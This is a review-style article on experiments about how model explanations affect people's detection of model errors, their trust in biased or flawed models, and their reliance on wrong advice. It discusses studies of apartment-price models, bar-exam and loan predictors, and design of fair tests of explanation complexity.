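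The study can't show whether the help made people better at telling good features from bad ones. Qu and colleagues chose only words that improved the classifier's predictions, so the right answer was always to accept the word as evidence. A pie chart might be just as persuasive for a word like "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, which was also strongly associated with one class in the data. Examples could do more to expose that problem if they showed readers that the word has nothing to do with what people wrote about religion.

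## How showing a model's internals affects the detection of its mistakes

In three of four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's price formula did less to correct its worst mistake than people who could not. The researchers had expected that seeing how the model worked would help people notice when it went wrong. For example, someone who knows that a model adds $350,000 for every bathroom can work out that it will overprice a small flat with three of them.

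The researchers first reported the experiments in 2018 and published the final version in 2021. They recruited 3,800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, so that readers can distinguish planned tests from patterns the researchers noticed afterwards.

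### The same predictions from four versions of the model

Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight features of each flat: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients, the numbers it multiplies each feature by.

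Models with different features usually make different predictions, which would have made the groups hard to compare. The researchers gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, then fitted the coefficients for the other six features with those two held fixed. They chose ordinary flats for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Each model explained 82 percent of the variation in prices.

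The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. Everyone practised on 10 flats and learned the true price after each estimate. Then they saw 12 new flats. For each one, people with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

The first ten of these flats were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them. One was a real flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The other was the invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and participants saw a predicted price of $1.5 million for it. The odd flats came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

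Everyone could see the number of bedrooms, even when the model ignored it, so they all had the information needed to question these prices. Decision researchers call this the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person.

The researchers preregistered a prediction that the groups would differ on the unusual flats, but didn't specify which would do better. Understanding the model might help people catch its mistakes or make them follow it more closely. The researchers suspected that visible coefficients would help.

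### Easier to simulate, but not followed more closely

The table shows average results for the ten ordinary flats in the first experiment.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance between own estimate and model's price | Error in estimating the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
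| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People could simulate the visible two-feature model best, as the researchers had predicted. But there was no significant difference between how closely one group followed this model and how closely the other followed the hidden eight-feature one ($155,000 and $151,000). The researchers had expected people to follow the visible model more closely, which would have been wise for ordinary flats.

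People estimated prices much more accurately with any of the models than without one. They would have done even better by copying the model's price, which was off by an average of roughly $180,000 on these flats.

Unfamiliarity with Manhattan's unusually high prices might have affected the results, so in the second experiment the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them close to the US median, and recruited 750 new people. The visible two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate, with an average error of $12,000 compared with $20,000 to $26,000 for the others, but people still did not follow it more closely than the hidden eight-feature model.

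### The flat with three bathrooms

In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat than people who could not (p = 0.003). The group that saw the two-feature model's coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's $1.5 million. The other three groups averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million.

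Before the second experiment, the researchers preregistered the prediction that visible coefficients would make people worse at correcting such mistakes, and the results supported it. The model predicted a scaled-down price of $150,000. People who could see the two-feature model's coefficients estimated $146,000 on average, while the other groups' averages ranged from $122,000 to $136,000.

The three-bathroom flat never existed, so there is no true price to compare these estimates with. The researchers are confident that the model overpriced it, which is reasonable because the flat has only one bedroom and bathrooms take up so much of its space.

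The results for the real two-bathroom flat were less clear. In both experiments, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's price, but people who saw them were further from the true selling price. These measures can disagree because an estimate $100,000 above the model's price and one $100,000 below it are equally far from the model's price, but not from the true price. People without a model were closer to the true price, on average, than people with one.

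The coefficients contained a clue to the mistake. When designing the test, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the large coefficient for bathrooms to work out which flats the model would overprice. But the researchers were looking for the model's weaknesses, while the participants were pricing one flat after another and had just seen ten ordinary ones.

### Weight of advice

The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's price after seeing it. For this, the researchers used weight of advice:

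weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's price, and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Suppose the model prices a flat at $1,000,000. Anna first estimates $600,000 and then raises this to $900,000, so her weight of advice is 300,000 / 400,000 = 0.75. Ben first estimates $900,000 and keeps that estimate, so his weight is 0. Both end up $100,000 from the model's price, but only Anna moved toward it after seeing it.

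Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate already equals the model's price, so the researchers left those cases out. The formula also doesn't account for the direction of the change. If Ben had lowered his estimate to $800,000, moving away from the model's price, his weight of advice would have been 1, the same as if he had adopted that price.

The researchers recruited 1,000 new people and excluded one who had technical problems. Participants estimated the prices of all 12 flats before they learned about the model. They then saw each flat again, along with their first estimate and the model's predicted price, and gave a final estimate. A fifth group saw the same information as the group with the hidden eight-feature model, but the predictions were attributed to a "human expert".

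The average weight of advice on the ordinary flats was 0.64 for both visible models, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model, 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model and 0.61 for the supposed expert. The researchers' planned comparison of the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one found no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether the advice seemed to come from a model or a person.

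But the paper's appendix shows that visible coefficients increased the weight of advice when both visible models were compared with both hidden ones (p = 0.001). This helped with ordinary flats, where people generally gained by following the model. The benefit was not consistent, however, because in the first experiment people who saw the coefficients ended up slightly further from the model's price on ordinary flats (p = 0.02).

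The harm seen in the first two experiments did not appear for the odd flats. People who saw the coefficients corrected the model's price about as much as people who did not. Committing to their own estimates first may have protected them, but the experiment also differed from the first two in other ways. Participants saw every flat twice, practised on only three flats and without the model, and no longer guessed what the model would predict. The experiment cannot show which change mattered.

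### Overload or anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then proposed two explanations for why the harm had appeared in the first two experiments but not in the third.

The first possible explanation is information overload. People may have overlooked the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms because the screen showed coefficients as well as the flat's features. The researchers mean that the display was too crowded for people to notice everything, not that the arithmetic overtaxed their memory. In the third experiment, people considered each flat before the coefficients appeared.

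The other explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who saw the two-feature formula could guess its inflated price quite accurately, so the number on their screen was high. People who could not see the coefficients apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower. In the third experiment, the screen instead showed each person's own first estimate of the selling price.

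The fourth experiment, with 800 new people, tested these ideas using only the two-feature model. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half of them saw a red warning to "take the unusual configuration of this apartment into consideration" whenever a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One of these flats was the three-bathroom flat described earlier. The other was even more unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model assigned $1,050,000 to its bathrooms alone.

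The table shows people's average estimates in millions of dollars.

| Flat and model's price | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, $1.5 million | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 350 square feet, $1.1 million | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Among people given no warning, those who saw the coefficients corrected the price less for both flats, as before. Nobody in this experiment had guessed the model's prediction first, so anchoring on such a guess cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the harm in the first two experiments.

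With the warning, people made larger corrections whether or not they saw the coefficients. The difference between the two groups disappeared for the 726-square-foot flat. For the smaller flat, it shrank from about $110,000 to $50,000 and was no longer significant. But a difference can lose significance by chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistics suggests that the warning reduced the difference for the first flat, but the evidence that it did so for the second is weak.

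These results fit the overload explanation, since a warning should help most where people would otherwise miss the layout. But the warning also told people to act on the layout, so someone who had noticed the three bathrooms but saw no reason to doubt the price would probably have lowered their estimate too. The researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so they inferred from the prices alone that people had missed something.

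The overload explanation also fits poorly with the first two experiments. The people who came closest to the inflated price were those with the visible two-feature model, which showed only two coefficients and a fixed adjustment. If overload had hidden the odd layout, the visible eight-feature model should have hidden it most, because it put far more numbers on the screen.

People may have thought the three-bathroom flat was expensive because they could see that the formula added $350,000 per bathroom. A small trial before the third experiment suggests that people pick up such values. In that trial, people estimated each flat's price before seeing the model's prediction, and those with the visible two-feature model made first estimates closer to the model's. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the coefficients from earlier flats. Anyone who applied the same rule to the three-bathroom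 flat would overprice it even if they had noticed its layout.

This would also fit the third experiment, in which people settled on their own prices before they saw any coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recognised from the start that understanding a model might lead people to follow it more closely, but none of the four experiments separates persuasion from overload. An experiment could do so by showing some people equally detailed but useless numbers. If overload is the problem, those numbers should hinder the detection of mistakes as much as the coefficients do.

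The evidence that visible coefficients caused harm is stronger than the evidence for why they did. The harm appeared in planned tests in the first, second and fourth experiments. The researchers thought of the two explanations only after the third experiment had failed to show the harm. They planned the tests of the warning in advance, but predicted only that groups would differ, not in which direction.

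The warning was also easier to provide in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which flats were unusual. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. Such a model would miss some and wrongly flag some ordinary ones, and the experiment does not show how people would respond to a warning that was often wrong.

### Visibility and the number of features

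In the first two experiments, whether people corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom flat depended more on whether they could see the coefficients than on the number of features, which designers often reduce to make a model easier to understand. The table gives the p-values for each factor's effect on how far people's estimates were from the model's price.

| Experiment | Coefficients visible or hidden | Two or eight features |
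|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.29 |
| 2 | less than 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.001 |

The third experiment shows the reverse pattern, which the paper's main text does not discuss. The researchers left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment because the number of features had not seemed to have a strong effect on catching mistakes. Given the third experiment's result, keeping that model would have been better. The fourth experiment confirms that visibility matters for a two-feature model, but not whether visibility matters as much for a larger one.

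When the researchers went back to the data from the first two experiments, they found that people shown all eight coefficients were the worst at simulating the model, followed it least on ordinary flats and made the least accurate estimates. They regard this as further support for the overload explanation.

The researchers made these comparisons after looking at the results, and not all of the differences were large. In the first experiment, people with this model made errors about $16,000 larger than those in the best group, or roughly 1 percent of the average price. The difference in simulation was larger, at $129,000, but an eight-term formula is harder to work out than a two-term one even if nobody overlooks anything. People may also have followed the model less because its negative coefficient for the total number of rooms looked like a mistake, although it compensated for the overlap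 with bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third experiment, people did not follow this model any less than the others.

### From coefficients to feature-importance charts

The visible models showed coefficients, not SHAP contributions. The coefficient for bathrooms is the same for every flat, but the three-bathroom flat would have an unusually long SHAP bar for bathrooms. The long bar might draw attention to the strange number of bathrooms, or it might make the high price look well justified. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

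The four experiments also tested only laypeople, one kind of model and one task. They included only three odd flats, two of them invented, and the clearest evidence of harm comes from the invented ones. The model overpriced all three because it valued extra bathrooms too highly. Visible coefficients might not stop people from correcting a price that is too low, or a mistake unrelated to a conspicuously large coefficient.

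Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested a larger variety of displays in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them bar charts from two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. The New York model was always the right answer because the researchers tested both models on New York listings.

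The charts showed between one and 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number affected people's choices. This gives little support to the idea that more detail makes faults harder to see. But people did not do well with any number of features, so adding more could not have lowered their accuracy much. They chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time with SHAP charts and 54.8 percent of the time with charts of random numbers.

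Dinu and colleagues designed the study partly to test how far the apartment-price findings generalise. The results suggest that a display that makes a model easier to simulate may not help people judge which of two models is better. They did not test whether people catch a single bad prediction. Every participant also saw some kind of chart, so the study cannot show what happens when the model's workings are hidden.

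More recent research offers only indirect evidence about overload. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested different displays for decisions about managing diabetes. Written explanations significantly improved people's accuracy, while the improvement from charts of past performance was only borderline significant. The paper attributes the weaker result to the charts taking more mental effort to read, but the charts and written explanations also contain different information, which could explain the difference just as well.

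It is unclear whether explanations generally demand more effort. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, describes earlier research on this as mixed. One study it cites found no significant difference in mental load between people who received explanations and people who saw only the AI's output. Mental effort also differs somewhat from overload as the term is used in the apartment-price experiments, because people can overlook a third bathroom without feeling that the task is hard.

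## Whether more elaborate explanations raise unearned trust

In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients did less to correct its worst mistake. A detailed display might also make a bad model look more trustworthy than it is. Some experiments support this idea, but in others, people trusted a flawed model less when the display showed more information, or trusted the simplest charts most. The results are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "complexity" to mean several different things.

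### What makes an explanation complex

Take a bar chart for the New York flat with only two bars, for bathrooms and floor area. A designer could make it more complex in at least four ways:

- **More features:** add bars for the maintenance fee, the distance to the subway and so on.
- **More visual elements:** add colours, grid lines or printed numbers that repeat what the bars already show.
- **More kinds of information:** add the model's overall accuracy, or the sale prices of similar flats.
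- **Harder inference:** replace the bars with a curve for each feature, so that readers have to work out for themselves which feature matters most.

One change can do several of these at once. Ceteris-paribus plots, for example, have a separate panel for each feature and contain different information from a SHAP chart. Readers must also judge a feature's importance from how far the prediction moves across its panel.

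Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested some kinds of complexity separately. They wrote if-then rules that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Their analysis covered 367 people, who used the rules to make or check recommendations. New concepts slowed people by about 20 seconds, longer explanations added about 10, and repeated conditions added a few seconds at most. People were faster when a concept was left inside a long rule than when the explanation defined and named it on a separate line.

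None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. The differences in time still show that the number of lines or features is a poor measure of how hard an explanation is to use. The experiment did not measure trust, and the studies that did usually changed several kinds of complexity at once.

### True but irrelevant detail

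*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that extra detail can raise unearned trust. The study used a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, which US lawyers must take to practise. Using only race and gender, the model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 percent of the time because most candidates in the data passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

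Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. The displays differed in how much they contained:

- **Basic display (28 people):** the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- **Display with accuracy (27 people):** the same information plus statistics about the model's accuracy.
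- **Fullest display (28 people):** all of this, plus charts of where the candidate's scores fell among the others and short profiles of three similar candidates.

The added information was correct but did little to show how the model worked. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance, which could have revealed that only race and gender counted. For the similar candidates, they gave the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The charts of grades and test scores also implied that the model used them.

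| Measure | Fullest display | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% in the other two groups |
| Wrongly following the model, as a share "of errors" | 89.3% | 75.3% in the other two groups |
| Trust rating | 25.3 | 16.8 with the basic display |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 in the other two groups |

The group that saw the accuracy statistics but not the further charts gave an average trust rating of 20.1, which did not differ significantly from the average of either other group.

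In the overreliance figures, "of errors" could refer to the model's wrong predictions or to the participants' own wrong answers. Either way, people who agree with a model more often will tend to score higher on this measure. People shown the fullest display may have agreed more with both good and bad predictions, so the increase doesn't show that the display made them worse at telling the two apart.

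The evidence about perceived fairness is mixed. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the basic display mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. The basic-display group also rated the model as less fair across races, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.8 in both other groups. But the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, bias in general or ethics. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions, and only three people were counted as partly right.

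Correll and colleagues call the added material "trust junk", a term that Wall and colleagues introduced in 2024 for visualizations that increase trust without a meaningful connection to the model. The experiment shows that such a display can raise people's trust, but not which part of it does, because the fullest display added the score charts and the similar candidates together. The amount of material could also have mattered more than its content.

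Some of the extra agreement may have been reasonable. The real results of similar candidates are useful evidence about whether someone will pass, so participants may have used them to reach the model's answer independently. That would not explain why they also trusted the model more. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the sizes of all these differences are uncertain.

### Better comprehension of a biased model

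In the experiments in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), however, people who understood a biased model better tended to trust it less. Of the 818 participants, 608 described themselves as beginners in machine learning or had no knowledge of it. The model recommended loans for 24 percent of men in a test set but only 1.4 percent of women. Participants saw seven scenarios. One compared a man and a woman who were identical in every listed feature except sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

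In the first part of the research, 438 people each saw one of six displays. These were LIME, ceteris-paribus plots, the two SHAP charts, ELI5 (a table with a coloured row for each feature's contribution) and Anchors (rules that consistently lead to the same prediction). The results table shows average total scores, and a higher score means more of that quality.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
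|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plots | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most when they saw ceteris-paribus plots or Anchors, even though they understood it least with those displays. Both leave readers to infer how much each feature matters, but that can't by itself explain all the differences in trust. The force plot and the waterfall plot contain the same SHAP contributions, yet trust was about six points lower with the force plot, which people read least accurately in the house-price experiments.

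Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28. This is a modest relationship, since it means that comprehension accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues then tested whether perceived bias could explain it, using a mediation analysis. This splits the relationship into a part that runs through perceived bias and a part that does not:

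- One more point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias.
- One more point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust.
- The part that runs through perceived bias is therefore 0.27 × (−2.35), or about −0.63 points of trust.
- The remaining part was +0.05 points, which was not significant.

This suggests that understanding alone did not lower trust, and that people trusted the model less when they understood it well enough to see that it treated women unfairly. However, the bias and trust scores overlap. The bias score included whether people thought the model was fair and used the right features, and the trust score included whether they would trust it with loan decisions. Someone who simply disliked the model would probably answer both sets of questions negatively, which would make the link between the scores look stronger.

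Participants' own interests also seemed to affect their trust. They trusted the model much more if they thought it would give them a loan, or would rightly refuse them one. Together, these beliefs were associated with a difference in trust of 1.26 standard deviations, far more than any change to the display produced in the later experiments. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people may also have expected a loan or a correct refusal because they already trusted the model.

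### Three controlled changes

Kaufman and colleagues recruited another 380 people to test whether changing the display or the model would affect trust. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to ceteris-paribus plots | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
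| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex version of the same display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first experiment compared ordinary ceteris-paribus plots with a version that showed the size and direction of each feature's effect when people moved the mouse over it. People trusted the biased model less when they used the more detailed version. Extra detail therefore doesn't always make a bad model more persuasive. Here it spared readers a difficult inference and made the effect of sex easier to see.

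The second experiment used a new display that combined parts of the charts people had understood well. One group saw the original model, and the other saw a model trained to approve men and women at similar rates, and older and younger people at similar rates. People trusted the fairer model more, as they should if their trust is calibrated. That model was slightly less accurate (79.0 percent versus 81.4 percent), so better predictions can't explain the higher trust. Some participants still thought the fairer model discriminated, just because its features included sex and age.

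The third experiment came closest to testing visual complexity. The researchers made a simpler version of the combined display by removing the axes, and a more complex version by adding a ceteris-paribus plot that appeared when people hovered over a feature. The model was equally biased in both versions and people's understanding was almost the same, but those who used the complex version saw less bias and trusted the model more.

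This is good evidence that a designer can raise trust in a biased model without improving it, but weaker evidence about complexity itself, because the added plots also contained a new kind of information. One of them showed how the prediction would change if the applicant's sex were different, which should have made the bias easier to find. People may have misread that plot or never opened it, or the extra panels may have made the model seem to weigh many factors carefully. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

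The small effects are also probably less certain than the reported statistics make them look. Each group had about 75 people, so a difference of 0.07 standard deviations would not be significant if the analysis used one score per person. Kaufman and colleagues apparently counted each person's answers to different scenarios or questions as separate observations. One person's answers tend to be alike, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. The small effect of the complex display therefore needs replication more than the clear effect of explicit values on comprehension does.

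### Placebo bars and simpler charts

If simply seeing a chart persuades people, a chart with no information should persuade them too. Researchers call such a chart a placebo explanation. In the 2020 Airbnb experiment by Dinu and colleagues, the placebo was a chart with random bars. People who saw it picked the more accurate model only somewhat less often than people who saw SHAP charts.

SHAP's advantage over random bars depended on the dataset. When the data had extra features with many empty values, people chose correctly 60.2 percent of the time with random bars and 69.5 percent with SHAP. With the other dataset, they did so 49.5 and 52.6 percent of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people shown random bars chose by the lower error printed on the screen rather than by the bars, although the instructions warned them not to rely on the error. Choosing the model with the lower error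 would have given the right answer in six out of ten cases with the first dataset and five out of ten with the second.

The experiment can't show whether random bars raise trust, because participants didn't rate how much they trusted the models. If a persuasive chart made both models look equally good, it wouldn't change which one people chose. The results are therefore compatible with those of Correll and colleagues.

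*Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the idea that complexity raises trust. The researchers showed 543 people ordinary data charts, with no AI involved, at three levels of complexity. The simplest charts compared two groups. The next level stacked the bars or added an uncertainty band around the lines, and the most complex charts showed six groups. Half the charts were about Covid, and the rest relabeled the same numbers as data on crop diseases in Croatia.

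People trusted the simpler charts more, mainly because they found them easier to understand. This effect appeared for line charts but not for bar charts, which people liked less to begin with. People also trusted the underlying data less when the chart was complex, partly because they thought complex charts showed the data source less clearly, although every chart showed it equally. The effect on trust in the data is less certain than the paper suggests, because the printed test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, not the reported 0.003.

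These results may not apply to trust in a model. Elhamdadi and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a chart and its data, and had not planted a flaw in either. Someone can find a cluttered chart unpleasant and still conclude that the model behind it is sophisticated. In the bar-exam experiment, though, people were also more satisfied with the fullest explanation, so clutter evidently did not bother them. The fullest display may have seemed helpful because each part was easy to read.

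More information can also raise trust up to a point and then lower it. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) found that this can depend on whether people are happy with the result. In that experiment, 103 online students received essay grades from an algorithm that adjusted the marks other students gave. Some saw only the grade, some also read how the algorithm worked, and some saw the original marks and the adjustments as well. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

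| Information | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among the disappointed students, trust was higher with the explanation and lower with the original marks. The amount of information made no significant difference overall. Kizilcec suggests that the marks either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The second possibility concerns the information's content rather than its amount, so this experiment also cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

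Two smaller studies found that trust rose with fuller explanations. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found this among eight clinicians, who also followed wrong suggestions too readily. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports average trust of 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with feature importance and 4.22 with an interactive explanation. That study had only 15 people across four conditions, so one or two unusually trusting participants could have produced much of the difference.

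### Whether the detail reveals the flaw

The effect of added detail on trust may depend on whether the detail helps people see what is wrong with the model, which would help reconcile the results. The bar-exam display added facts that didn't reveal the role of race and gender, and people trusted the model more. In the loan experiment, explicit values made the effect of sex clearer, and people trusted the model less.

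Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested something close to this. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime, then asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three sets of rules that imitated it. All three sets matched the model's predictions in at least 97 percent of cases.

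| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the person's record | 10% |
| Imitation without race, gender or the person's record | 70% |
| Imitation with the person's record but not race or gender | 88% |

The "record" here means earlier jail time and failures to appear in court, the features the students considered most relevant. Adding them did little to raise trust when race and gender were also visible. The students' written reasons confirmed that they judged the model mostly by whether race and gender appeared.

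An explanation can leave out race and still closely match the model's predictions because other features contain much of the same information. In the extreme case, if two features always have the same value, a rule that uses the first makes the same predictions as a rule that uses the second, even if only using the second feature is objectionable. An explanation that matches the model's predictions therefore may not reveal which features the model uses.

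There were only about ten students for each set of rules, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10 and 88 percent is too large to dismiss easily. The explanations were rules rather than feature-importance charts, and all described a biased model. The students might also have rejected a fair model that used race only to correct for bias in other features.

The same distinction applies to models with faults unrelated to discrimination. Suppose the display for the three-bathroom flat also showed the model's accuracy on thousands of ordinary flats. The accuracy figure would be true and reassuring, but almost useless for judging this prediction. A note that the data contained no one-bedroom flats with three bathrooms would be shorter and give the reader a good reason to doubt it.

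But even relevant detail, such as the visible coefficients in the apartment-price experiments, may not help readers who don't know enough to recognise the fault. Most people know that a loan model shouldn't favour men, but far fewer would know that $350,000 is too much to add for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat. This may be one reason why a clearer explanation helped readers notice the fault in the loan model but not in the price model.

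Making explanations shorter does not reliably prevent unearned trust either. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure of an answer seemed most likely to accept a wrong one when they were given a short explanation of where it came from. Style may also matter less than content. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Both studies tested text written by language models, so they offer only indirect evidence about charts.

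### What a fair test of complexity would need

An experiment that tests visual complexity alone would have to give both groups the same information. One group could see plain SHAP bars, and the other could see the same bars with grid lines, extra colours and decorative panels that repeat the contributions. A short quiz should confirm that both groups understood the contributions equally well, because a difference in understanding could also explain a difference in trust.

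Testing whether the amount of information affects trust would require different groups. One group could see extra facts related to the model's flaw, and another could see the same number of facts unrelated to it, in the same layout. If only the amount matters, trust should change equally in both groups. A third group that saw meaningless filler, like the random bars Dinu and colleagues used, would show how much of the change came from filling the screen.

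As in any test of calibration, each display would also have to appear with both a sound model and a flawed one. The experimenter could then measure how well trust distinguishes between them:

calibration gap = average trust in the sound model − average trust in the flawed model

Suppose people who see a plain display rate their trust in a sound model at 4.0 out of 7 and in a flawed one at 3.5, a gap of 0.5. If a fuller display raises these ratings to 4.6 and 4.1, the gap stays the same, so the added detail has increased trust in both models without helping people tell them apart. If the ratings instead become 4.6 and 3.0, the gap grows to 1.6, and the detail has helped people distinguish the sound model from the flawed one.

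Such a test would need many more people than most of these studies had. A researcher would need roughly 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two displays, about the size of the effect in the third loan experiment. With groups of 28, like those in the bar-exam experiment, the difference would have to be about 0.75 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the calibration gap would take about 785 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in total. Asking each person to rate several models would reduce that number, but seeing one model could affect how people judged the next.

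## How explanations affect reliance on wrong advice, and what reduces it

Experiments that record people's decisions test more directly than trust ratings whether explanations protect people from a model's mistakes. In most of these experiments, people often followed wrong advice, with or without an explanation. Researchers explain this in two main ways, which suggest different remedies.

### A sign of competence or a cost of checking

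In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people form a general impression of the model's competence and rarely study each recommendation closely. The mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. Checking the explanation takes slow, deliberate thinking, which people tend to avoid. This account would also fit the bar-exam experiment, in which true but irrelevant detail raised trust ratings.

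Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, agree that people avoid effort, but think they do so strategically. People weigh what checking would cost them against what they would gain from it. As a rough rule, they check the advice if

chance that the advice is wrong × gain from catching the mistake > effort of checking

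Someone who expects one in five pieces of advice to be wrong, and would earn 50 cents for each mistake they catch, gains 10 cents on average from each check. If a check takes two minutes of tedious work, many people will reasonably not bother.

On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations tested saved people little work. For example, checking a model's calorie estimate for every ingredient in a photographed meal takes about as much effort as estimating the calories oneself.

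The two accounts make different predictions about an explanation that is tedious to read. If people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, they should follow more wrong advice with it than without it. If they weigh the effort of reading it against the benefit, they should ignore it and follow about as much wrong advice as they would without it. For designers, the competence account suggests pushing people to think about the explanation, while the cost-benefit account suggests making mistakes easier to spot.

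Both could be partly right. When an explanation makes a model look competent, people think it is less likely to be wrong, so checking its advice seems less worthwhile.

### A few seconds per explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident that people pay little attention to explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they saw data such as grades and debts, made a first prediction, saw the model's advice, and made a final prediction. The model was right for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw feature importance as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text.

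Some of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, which the researchers had added to test whether people were paying attention. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed this instruction. The researchers first suspected that these people hadn't taken the task seriously, but their answers were about as accurate as those of people who did it in a laboratory.

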